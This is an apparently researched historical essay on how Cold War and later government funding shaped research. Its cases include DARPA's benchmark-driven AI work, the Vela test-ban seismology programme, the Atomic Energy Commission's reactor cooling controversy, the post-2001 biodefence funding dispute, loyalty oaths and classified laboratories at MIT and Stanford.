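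A typical score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the computer's transcript divided by the number of words in the correct version. A single number makes it easy to see who is ahead, but every error counts equally, however much it changes the meaning. If the sentence is "Do not fire on the ships in the northern harbour", leaving out "not" gives an error rate of 10%, the same as leaving out either "the".

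The evaluations helped everyone adopt the best techniques quickly. The National Research Council adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches, and that critics saw them as a retreat from basic research.

Researchers who lived through the shift from open-ended funding to measured results still disagree about it. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The older ones remembered a small community living on "patient money" from DARPA, with no deliverables. Researchers showed one another toy demonstrations, and success meant getting a machine to do something no machine had done before. Shared benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One participant attributed much of this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director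 in 2001, and summarised his attitude as "show me the metrics".

Some interviewees regretted that this had held back risky ideas. New methods often perform badly at first, and they thought funders' impatience had helped to keep neural networks, the basis of today's AI, out of favour until about 2011. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together and rid the field of theories that were elegant but didn't work. Both could be right, since neural networks were hard to fund in 2001 because of their low scores but became hard to ignore a decade later when they scored well.

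It is hard to say how much of this DARPA caused. The annual speech tests began well before Tether arrived, and other interviewees named earlier DARPA managers as important. Statistical methods, which were well suited to measurement, spread at about the same time. The field also grew too large for its old way of judging work, which relied on everyone knowing everyone else. The number of people publishing in its main conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and a community of that size would probably have wanted a common standard even without a military sponsor.

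Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, most of them in North America, so the interviews miss anyone who left the field after their ideas scored badly on benchmarks. Nearly all the interviewees had come to think benchmarks were insufficient, though many still considered them necessary. One complained that the typical paper has to "get another 2%" on some test.

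### What the Pentagon asks for now

DARPA still funds AI research, including through its 2026 AI Forge programme, and some of the original centres still depend on military money. Carnegie Mellon reported in 2023 that 42% of its research funding came from the Defense Department. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines what the department says it wants from the research it funds. Lucy Suchman also co-wrote the 1984 critique of Strategic Computing.

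They started with 46,175 calls for proposals from a public government database, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then kept only those in PDF format, leaving 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the text, sort it into 40 topics and find calls that the department reissued each year under nearly the same title. They then chose documents to read closely, including ones from three long-running basic research programmes and, of the 101 DARPA documents that mentioned AI, the ones that referred to battlefield use.

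Widder and colleagues argue that researchers and the military enlist each other. The military's side is visible in its calls for proposals. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. In many calls, officials praise a technique, add that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix that, a pattern Widder and colleagues name "one small problem". For example, officials write that machine learning may have mastered chess and Go, but that it is not clear it can handle "problems of practical interest".

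Influence in the other direction appears in the timing. Officials usually asked for a technique after academics had made it popular. In 2018 one call complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls from that period barred it altogether. By about 2021 officials were treating its military use as inevitable, although they still listed many of the same faults. The Pentagon had not led researchers to deep learning. It followed them, and then asked for military versions. (The lag could be long: a call devoted to generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014, came out in 2024.)

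This is good evidence about how officials describe their aims, but much weaker evidence about research. Widder and colleagues did not study which proposals won or what the winners did, and they call their findings indicative. They chose striking documents, so we can't tell from their examples how common such language is. A professor can put "battlefield" in a proposal and then do the work they had planned anyway, as oceanographers once did when they presented their projects as relevant to the Navy. But a call may also change research, if someone reads it, drops an idea and never applies. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to compare the calls with winning and losing proposals, and then with the papers both groups of applicants later published.

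## Did race-driven programmes ever build safety research?

Besides technology for competing with the Soviet Union, ARPA funded research from 1959 on detecting nuclear explosions, so that the United States could agree to limit testing without having to trust its rival. This is the clearest case of a Cold War agency building up safety research, in the broad sense of research on keeping a dangerous technology under control. The Atomic Energy Commission's work on reactor safety was more troubled, and hundreds of microbiologists came to oppose their main funder over the biodefence programme that followed the 2001 anthrax attacks. Useful points of comparison are who chose the research questions, whether the sponsor wanted to know the answers, whether researchers could publish them, and what happened to people who reported bad news.

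### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear testing on 31 October 1958. According to an early paper on the programme, *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, American policy was to sign only if an effective system could police the ban. A test in the open air is hard to hide because it produces a flash and radioactive fallout. An underground test mostly produces seismic waves, which can be mistaken for those from the thousands of earthquakes that occur every year.

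One way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is to look at how the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Background noise can hide this first movement if the event is small or far away, and a country that wanted to cheat would choose a small explosion. The negotiators therefore needed to know how small an explosion a network could identify. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theories and how to interpret the data.

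An expert panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner recommended more basic research in seismology. The Pentagon acted on its report in September 1959, and ARPA funded the resulting programme, Vela, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Vela Uniform, the part that dealt with underground tests, started with $10 million in its first year and was spending at an annual rate of about $66 million in the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country. Seismology had been a small academic field with no funder on that scale. Either the $66 million rate didn't last or it covered much more than seismology, because the National Research Council puts the programme's total seismology spending before 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year.

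Part of this money paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 120 stations in some 60 countries, which DARPA's *Vela* lists among the programme's achievements. Earlier stations had used a variety of instruments, which made their records hard to compare, but these all had the same equipment and accurate clocks. The Navy kept its maps of the sea floor secret in those years, but scientists anywhere could get copies of the network's records. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used these records to work out which way the rock slips in earthquakes along the mid-ocean ridges. His results became some of the best early evidence for plate tectonics.

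The diplomatic results were more modest. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. The Seismological Society of America credits Vela and its successors with the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. The society has an interest in saying so because it represents the people the programme funded, but no other programme did comparable work for the American negotiators.

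In the 1960s the sponsor had good reason to want reliable answers, whatever they were. Officials who favoured a test ban needed proof that they could police it, and those who opposed one needed to know what the Soviet Union was testing. By the 1980s the research had become less welcome. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974. The accusation relied on estimates of the size of Soviet explosions, and those estimates depended on geology.

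The following numbers are rounded, but close to the real ones. The magnitude of an explosion in Nevada equals 4 plus 0.8 times the base-10 logarithm of its yield in kilotons. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and transmits the signal better, so the same explosion there registers about 0.4 higher. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of 6.14. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

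University seismologists who pointed this out met resistance. One of them, interviewed in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, recalled "exceedingly conservative people" who denied that seismology could do the job, particularly at DARPA, which had built up the field. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the 1982 to 1990 talks on how to verify two earlier treaties changed attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

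The seismologists who disagreed with the government seem to have suffered little for it. The Columbia scientist testified at at least five congressional hearings while Democrats controlled Congress. Paul Richards has worked at Columbia since 1971 and has also advised on arms control. He was still lecturing in 2026, at Princeton, on what happens when policymakers are hostile to a conclusion that the technical community strongly holds (Program on Science and Global Security, 2026). Both men had university posts and could publish, and the other party in Congress wanted to hear from them. Their memories are little evidence of how seismologists who worked for contractors or inside DARPA fared.

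Researchers' funding was less secure than their freedom of speech. ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million by 1982. Universities received around $6 million a year until 1983, so most of the cuts probably fell on large arrays of instruments, which had been expensive to install. But inflation more than halved the real value of the universities' funding between 1970 and 1982.

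In 1990 Congress took some of ARPA's money to create a university programme under the Air Force. The programme awarded 57 grants and contracts, but its budget was in doubt every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. In 1996 the United States signed a comprehensive test ban, which required monitoring of sound waves in the ocean and the atmosphere and of radioactive particles, as well as seismic waves. Yet the main fund for outside researchers dropped from about $12 million in fiscal year 1996 to $8.8 million in 1997. The Energy Department had $69.6 million for monitoring research that year, but it divided the money among four national laboratories and spent almost two-thirds of it on satellites, so little was left for universities despite the large total.

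### The Atomic Energy Commission and its reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. By the 1960s its leaders justified nuclear power mainly by the country's need for electricity, so the government was rushing more to meet that need than to beat a rival state.

The two jobs came into conflict early. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. The commissioners approved construction anyway and refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. Walker and Wellock, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of nuclear regulation (2010), quote one commissioner's worry that waiting for proper assurance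 "might delay a very important program". In 1957 Congress required the advisers' reports on licence applications to be public.

The larger conflict concerned emergency cooling. The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before it melts. Engineers expected the containment building around a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In the 1960s utilities began to order much larger reactors. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a melted core could break through the containment. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

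The commission planned to test them in LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. The regulatory staff needed the results to judge licence applications, but Milton Shaw, whose division was responsible for developing reactors, controlled the research. His superiors and Congress wanted a breeder as soon as possible, and when budgets tightened, he moved money from safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to safety research on breeders. According to the NRC's official history *Containing the Atom*, spending on water-reactor safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

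Nobody else wanted to make up the difference. The White House budget office asked why safety research should grow when the commission was licensing reactors it had already judged safe. Manufacturers thought their designs had ample margins and that the commission should pay to answer questions its own people had raised. The regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, but their caseload grew sevenfold, so each person had nearly five times as much to review. The contractor in Idaho also managed LOFT badly, and in 1967 the commission redesigned the project and insisted on strict standards for its parts. LOFT did not run its first test with nuclear fuel until December 1978.

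In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four smaller "semiscale" tests to help design LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The computer programs the commission relied on had failed to predict this. The tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, because the model was a poor copy of one. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where real plants had two to four, so water had fewer ways to reach the core.

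Early in 1971, Oak Ridge scientists found more problems with the metal tubes, or cladding, that hold the fuel. Industry tests had suggested that overheated cladding would swell by no more than 60%, but the scientists found it could swell by more than 100%, enough to obstruct the cooling water. Manufacturers also said that cladding would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F, but the scientists found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

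The commission tried to keep these results private. Harold Price, the director of regulation, set up a task force under the engineer Stephen Hanauer and wanted no public discussion until it had reported. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, learned of the problem only after two of its members heard about it on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971.

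Hanauer meanwhile found that the research team was breaking up. Eight of the twelve people in Idaho who worked on support for LOFT were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. Engineers had dismantled the semiscale model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked one of Shaw's deputies, who told him about the cladding. The layoffs resulted from budget decisions made before the bad news arrived, so they were not a punishment, but they removed people who could have found out how serious the problem was. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then asked the budget office for emergency funds and received $2 million. One of his senior managers thought they needed $30 million to $40 million more.

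On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the commission issued interim rules. In an accident, cladding could not exceed 2,300°F, it had to cool before it became brittle, and no more than 1% of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that the emergency coolant would miss the core in the first phase of an accident, as it had in the semiscale tests. Some plants would have to cut power, by as much as 7 or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida. The bad test results had therefore affected regulation within months. But the rules were weak, since the Oak Ridge results showed that cladding could become brittle well below 2,300°F if it stayed hot long enough. The second rule forbade brittleness but did not specify how engineers should prove that a design would avoid it.

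That July the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had grown out of campus protest two years earlier, attacked the commission's position, calling the emergency systems "likely to fail" and demanding a halt to new operating licences. In October it published a critique of the interim rules. William Cottrell, who ran the safety programme at Oak Ridge, privately raised some of the same doubts with the commission in more cautious language. Members of Hanauer's own task force disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. In December the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant, near New York City, decided it did not have enough information to grant one.

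The commission had hoped to settle the matter quietly but now had to hold public hearings. They began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings revealed how divided the commission's own experts were about the interim rules, and the evidence from Oak Ridge led to stricter limits in the final rule, including a lower maximum temperature of 2,200°F. The outside critics had contributed almost no new data. *Containing the Atom* notes that the first report from the Union of Concerned Scientists contained no new information on emergency cooling. The report mattered because it put government researchers' results in front of the public and forced officials to defend how they had interpreted those results.

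The evidence on what happened to dissenters is mixed. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, left in 1973 after 18 years, and the Children's Museum of Oak Ridge says that the Nixon administration fired him. In an interview published by the laboratory, Weinberg said he and Shaw had disagreed over which reactor to build. Shaw was committed to the liquid-metal breeder, while Weinberg preferred a molten-salt design because he thought it safer. His case therefore can't show that anyone lost a job simply for reporting a bad test result, but it does suggest that a laboratory head took a risk by questioning the commission's favourite project. In September 1974 a respected safety researcher in Idaho resigned, and the *New York Times* reported his accusations against the commission on its front page.

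The commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that abolished the commission, and its two successors began work the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and received its own research office, and a separate agency took over development. President Nixon had asked Congress for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, hoping that it would approve plants faster, so the split was not simply a victory for the safety critics, who had long compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

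Historians employed by the NRC wrote both *Containing the Atom* and the short history, and the NRC has some reason to be hard on the commission it replaced. Both works criticise the old commission's secrecy, but they also defend its engineers. *Containing the Atom* concludes that the cooling problems eventually proved solvable and that critics ignored tests that had gone well. If so, Seaborg and Shaw were roughly right that the technical danger was smaller than it looked, but they could not have known this in 1971 because they had delayed the experiments needed to find out.

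The separation has also proved reversible. In August 2025 three Democratic members of Congress wrote to the Energy Department to question a presidential order that, in their view, gave it a role in decisions legally reserved for the NRC. They reminded the department why Congress had split the two functions in 1974 (American Nuclear Society, *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE*, 2025). The White House had removed one NRC commissioner before his term ended, and another told Congress that he could lose his job any day, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*.

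### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The government responded by greatly increasing research on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The adversaries were terrorists rather than a rival state, but the urgency resembled that of 1957. Most of the new money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). From February 2002 the institute called in panels of experts from universities, industry and government to help it develop a strategic plan and research agendas for biodefence. This gave scientists a say in the agenda, within limits the administration had already set.

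The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Budgets are in millions of dollars, and the grant numbers for 2005 are estimates.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Other budget | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
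| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists protested to the director of the NIH in a letter published in *Science*. *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005) argued that biodefence was diverting money from research that mattered more for public health. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who organised the letter, called it a "no-confidence vote". The signatories had all received NIH grants in the field or helped to award them (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). They compared grants before and after the start of fiscal year 2001 and found that funding for bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold. Grants on harmless microbes that biologists use as models had fallen by 41% (UCSF, 2005), and those on germs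 that are not potential weapons had fallen by 27% (Down To Earth, *Obsessive compulsive funding*).

NIAID replied on 17 March that these numbers were misleading. It said the signatories had compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter. They had used the records of only four of the review panels that handled research on how bacteria work, when there were 21 such panels in 2000 and 30 in 2004. They had also searched a public database for disease names, and a word like "plague" appears in the summaries of many projects that don't study plague.

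The first objection is right that the signatories exaggerated the decline, but correcting for time does not remove it. The periods lasted 60 and 52 months. If the NIH awarded grants at a steady rate, the 41% fall in the raw count becomes a 32% fall per month (0.59 × 60/52 = 0.68), and the 27% fall becomes 16%. The problem with the review panels is more serious, because if applications on the same subjects had moved to other panels, the signatories would have counted a reorganisation as a cut.

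NIAID's figures do not settle the question either. Its budget outside biodefence rose by 52% between 2000 and 2005, slightly faster than the NIH budget as a whole. But this money also covered AIDS, allergies and the immune system, so the total could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. The institute's count of grants on how bacteria work rose sharply from 2003, but it included biodefence grants, and the signatories had never denied that those were increasing. A fair test would have followed grants on the same non-biodefence bacteria across every review panel, but neither side published one.

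The categories also overlapped. Before 2003 the institute had paid for work on anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget. It then moved many of these projects to the biodefence budget, which freed money for other grants but made the growth of biodefence look larger. Biodefence money also supported research on influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning. This is partly why spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004.

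The grant count in the institute's reply supports the signatories in a different way. Spending on research grants outside biodefence rose by 40% from 2000 to 2005, but the number of those grants rose by less than 4% over the period and fell by 6% after 2003. NIAID blamed rising costs per grant and a flattening budget. A microbiologist seeking funding in 2005 would have noticed the fall in the number of grants more than the growth in spending.

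The dispute over the counts reflected a disagreement about how the new $1.5 billion a year would otherwise have been spent. The signatories imagined the NIH spending it on microbiology in general. NIAID replied that the administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence, and that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. On that assumption, the academic field could only gain. NIAID was probably right about 2003, since the administration was unlikely to fund basic bacteriology on that scale so soon after the anthrax letters. Its argument is weaker for later years, when officials could have widened the programme.

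The signatories do not seem to have suffered much for speaking out. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 NIH staff scientists joined the protest and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. A *Washington Post* editorial criticised the protesters for not taking the terrorist threat seriously enough, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) reprints two letters written in response. But in Ebright's view, the protest changed little. He told OpEdNews in 2007 that everything in the letter was still true.

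Biodefence funding also led to a dispute about accidents. It paid for new high-containment laboratories, and more people began to handle dangerous microbes. Three researchers at Boston University caught tularaemia in 2004, and Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella* in 2006. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Critics argued that each new laboratory was another place where something could go wrong. Supporters replied that new buildings and better training made each laboratory safer, and that stricter reporting rules would make accidents appear more common. Nobody could calculate an accident rate to settle the dispute, because as of 2007 no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had.

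### How far the comparison goes

These programmes are famous and well documented, and they aren't a random sample of government-funded safety research, so they can't show how often a race produces good safety research. Vela is enough to refute the claim that a race never does. It is also the only one of the three in which the adversary was a rival state, and even there the money was for an agreement with that rival.

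Safety research may do well when the sponsor wants the answer. The contrast between Vela and the reactor programme fits this, but the two differed in many other ways, including the competence of their contractors and the state of the federal budget. Comparisons within a single programme are more convincing. At the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulatory staff and Shaw's division worked under the same commissioners, in the same years and with the same uncertain data. Shaw's division, which had to deliver a breeder, gave research on emergency cooling less money, even though the regulatory staff, who had to approve reactors, wanted more of it. Similarly, seismologists improved their methods between the 1960s and the 1980s but found DARPA less receptive once their results got in the way of a government that wanted to keep testing.

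Shaw's cuts to reactor safety research from 1968 to 1971 may have been a reasonable choice with a limited budget. Regulators and advisers nearly always ask for more research, because they take the blame if something goes wrong and do not pay for the experiments. However, this does not explain why the commission hid the results from Congress.

Critics in all three disputes also depended on information that others had collected. The seismologists who challenged the government used records from stations that ARPA had paid for and opened to everyone. The Union of Concerned Scientists used tests that the Atomic Energy Commission had run and failed to keep quiet, and the microbiologists searched the NIH's public database of grants. None of them could have paid for the networks or experiments, and the microbiologists' mistakes show how much the database's contents limited them.

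## What happened to secrecy, dissent and academic independence?

Outside critics eventually saw the results of the reactor tests, but many other government contracts required researchers to keep their results secret. Some researchers also had to swear a loyalty oath in the 1950s or, more recently, declare ties to foreign governments. These conditions limit different freedoms. An engineer on a secret contract may have chosen the topic and still be unable to publish. A physicist who can publish everything may hesitate to criticise the agency that renews the grant.

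### The oath and the affidavit

The NDEA, the 1958 education law, required anyone who took its loans or fellowships to swear an oath of allegiance to the United States. They also had to sign a "disclaimer affidavit", swearing that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that taught the overthrow of the government by force or other illegal means. According to Maher's *Divided by Loyalty*, Senator Karl Mundt added these provisions in the final minutes of the Senate's deliberations, and the Senate accepted them without debate. Applicants for NSF fellowships had already been signing such an affidavit since 1950.

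Most of the anger was about the affidavit. In November 1959 Harvard turned down $357,873 in loan money, and Yale withdrew from the loan programme at the same time. The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan Funds* (1959) quotes Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, who argued to the government that the affidavit was superfluous given the oath, would not stop the people it was meant to catch, and singled out students, and the neediest of them, for distrust. Eight other colleges, including Princeton, Oberlin and Swarthmore, had already rejected the money.

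By 1962, 32 colleges had refused to take part or had withdrawn, while 166 had protested and kept the money. Both groups were small compared with the roughly 1,200 institutions that joined at least one of the act's programmes. Vassar was one of the 166. Its faculty had passed a resolution deploring the affidavit, but its president told students in January 1960 that the college would keep offering the loans (Vassar College's *January 13, 1960*). Refusing was easier for a rich college. A 1961 student editorial, which The Harvard Crimson later quoted, called Harvard one of the few institutions "still wealthy enough to defy Congress". Harvard took $240,000 as soon as the affidavit was dropped, and by 1964 it was asking for $1 million.

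Senator Strom Thurmond defended the affidavit by arguing that nobody had to accept a loan. That argument is fair for students who had other ways to pay, but weak for those who didn't. Universities' refusals to take part had a similar problem, because needy students who were willing to sign lost access to the federal loans. Harvard reduced the harm by greatly expanding its own loans.

As a senator, John F. Kennedy had led earlier attempts to repeal the affidavit, but they failed in the House. In 1962 another senator attached the repeal to an NSF bill while the Senate was rushing through minor business, The Harvard Crimson reported. Kennedy, by then president, signed the bill on 16 October. The new law, *Public Law 87-835* (1962), kept the oath but replaced the affidavit with a penalty of up to five years in prison for members of registered Communist organisations who applied for the money.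 Applicants for fellowships also had to declare their criminal records, and the commissioner of education could refuse or revoke a fellowship that he thought was "not in the best interests of the United States".

The repeal was therefore only a partial victory for academic freedom. Students gained a good deal by no longer having to disown a belief, but graduate fellows now depended more openly on an official's judgement. Neither the old rules nor the new ones restricted what students could study or publish.

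### Secret research at MIT

Classified research restricted publication, and by the late 1960s MIT managed a great deal of it in two "special laboratories". Lincoln Laboratory, in the suburb of Lexington, got 98% of its money from the Pentagon. It worked on radar for missile defence and on ways to detect people under dense foliage in Vietnam. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for submarine missiles. Everyone on its payroll, including students, needed a security clearance. These details come from *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011), which is also the main source for what follows.

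In December 1968, fifty senior MIT faculty members, including the heads of physics, chemistry and biology, signed a statement against the misuse of science. They asked everyone at MIT to stop research on 4 March 1969 and spend the day discussing the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) reproduces the text, which opposed missile defence, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons.

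Physics graduate students had proposed the stoppage, but they soon split with the professors. The students wanted MIT to give up all Pentagon research money. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists, and MIT's administration made the day much less of a protest by cancelling classes. The talks drew large crowds, but most of the laboratories worked as usual. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, scientists who disapproved of the stoppage announced a 16-hour "work-in".

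MIT then set up a panel to decide the future of the special laboratories. It recommended keeping both, moving them towards civilian work, and stopping work on weapons that were close to deployment. A standing committee, which some laboratory staff called the "morals committee", would vet new contracts. Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel, wanted stricter limits, including a ban on research for counter-insurgency. But he also opposed separating the laboratories from MIT, because MIT would then be unable to restrict their work.

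The experiment lasted about a year. MIT replaced Draper as director with Charles Miller, a civil engineer, and Draper told reporters that he had been fired. In October 1969 an antiwar coalition obtained a private memo of Miller's and said it proved that the conversion was "nothing but a fraud", but Miller strongly denied this (Sternhell, 1969, *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*).

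Whatever Miller intended, money was a serious obstacle to converting the Instrumentation Laboratory to civilian research. MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had shown that conversion was possible on a small scale. In 1966 it held $300,000 in research contracts, all from defence sponsors. By 1969 its researchers had moved from missile re-entry into air pollution, desalination and medicine, doubled their outside funding and cut the defence share to 35%. Defence funding had fallen only to about $210,000, so most of the change came from adding civilian work. The Instrumentation Laboratory was spending around $53 million a year, roughly 90 times the smaller laboratory's funding, and no civilian agency was likely to replace a large part of that. Ascher Shapiro, who worked at the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, told the faculty in March 1970 that converting the special laboratories would only increase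 competition for scarce civilian money, and he supported separating them from MIT.

In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, said that neither the laboratory nor its sponsors would accept the restrictions. The talks of 4 March may have had little to do with the decision. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a book review, argues that the administration seriously considered separation only after students began trying to storm the building.

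### Did separation change the work?

The Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit organisation in 1973 and stayed in its buildings next to the campus. It worked on the Trident and Minuteman missiles, and MIT graduate students still did research there as "Draper Fellows". Bridger quotes the historian Stuart Leslie's judgment that "nothing had changed except on paper".

Lincoln Laboratory stayed with MIT. By the early 1980s it was getting about a quarter of its budget from President Reagan's missile-defence programme, and in 1986 an MIT review found that it had not broadened its civilian work as the panel had asked. Both Lincoln and the laboratory that had left MIT went on doing mainly military research, because the Pentagon was still paying for it.

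Stanford acted against both classified research on campus and its contract laboratory. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), the university admitted in 1966 that its electronics laboratories had been running a secret CIA study for eight years. Frederick Terman defended the contracts, saying that academic freedom included the freedom to take on secret work and that Harvard officially banned such work but let professors do it as consultants. In April 1969 students occupied a laboratory for nine days, and later that month the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. About $2 million of contracts no longer qualified. Twenty-five staff moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a few miles away, and took $800,000 of contracts with them.

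In 1969 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which Stanford owned, held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's own $16.4 million. A majority of the committee that studied SRI's future wanted Stanford to sell SRI to the institute itself and forbid work on chemical weapons and counter-insurgency. The trustees gave up ownership without imposing any restrictions. Stanford thus lost any say over SRI's work, including almost two-thirds of the military research the university had owned.

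I think Leslie is right about the weapons but too dismissive about the universities. A graduate student in a department without secret contracts can discuss a thesis with anyone and publish it, and a foreign student can join the project. These were real gains in openness, especially at Stanford, where a third of the students in the electronics laboratories had held clearances. But engineers who wanted to do classified work lost some freedom, because they had to move elsewhere. And separation did nothing to stop the Pentagon from influencing unclassified research through its choice of projects, as the students who examined Stanford's contracts in 1971 found.

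### The cost of speaking out

Most research contracts did not forbid scientists to criticise the government, but government advisers were more vulnerable if they did. Many of the physicists Eisenhower appointed as advisers after Sputnik used their position to argue for arms control. When several advisers publicly opposed a missile-defence system and a supersonic aircraft that President Nixon wanted, he dismantled the advisory system, though the scientists kept their university posts. Bridger finds that later advisers came more often from military and industrial work and had less independence.

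Physicists also restrained one another. In 1967 Charles Schwartz of Berkeley, who had an Air Force grant, sent Physics Today a letter against the Vietnam War, and the editors refused to publish it because it was not about physics. He then proposed letting 1% of the American Physical Society's members force a vote on any "matter of concern". The members rejected this by three to one, and Schwartz later said that physicists knew "which side their bread is buttered on".

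Opposition to the amendment came partly from fear for grants, and the magazine's editors reported that members worried about federal funding for major projects. But that fear doesn't explain every vote against it. Eugene Saletan, who advised a radical student group and had demonstrated against the war, opposed the amendment because he wanted one society that dealt only with physics. Others doubted that physicists had any special competence in foreign policy.

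### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Until then, few Americans outside the government had studied cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that they had used no secret material. But according to an internal history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency still regarded the technique as classified.

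In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' society that published Hellman's work, warning that articles on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers that October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal, but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court found him guilty. After talking to their families, the students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers. Nobody prosecuted them. Meyer's letter frightened people, although a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative, as Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

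The government took official action against some inventors. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison. It gave no reasons and no end date, and withdrew the order only after a public outcry.

The NSA had serious reasons for concern. Cryptographic equipment stays in service for decades, and in 1982 the agency was working on codes meant to last until 2030, so a published discovery could weaken machines that would be expensive to replace. Foreign governments could also learn from open papers how to protect their messages, or that someone could already read those messages. But American businesses were starting to send valuable information between computers and needed good encryption too.

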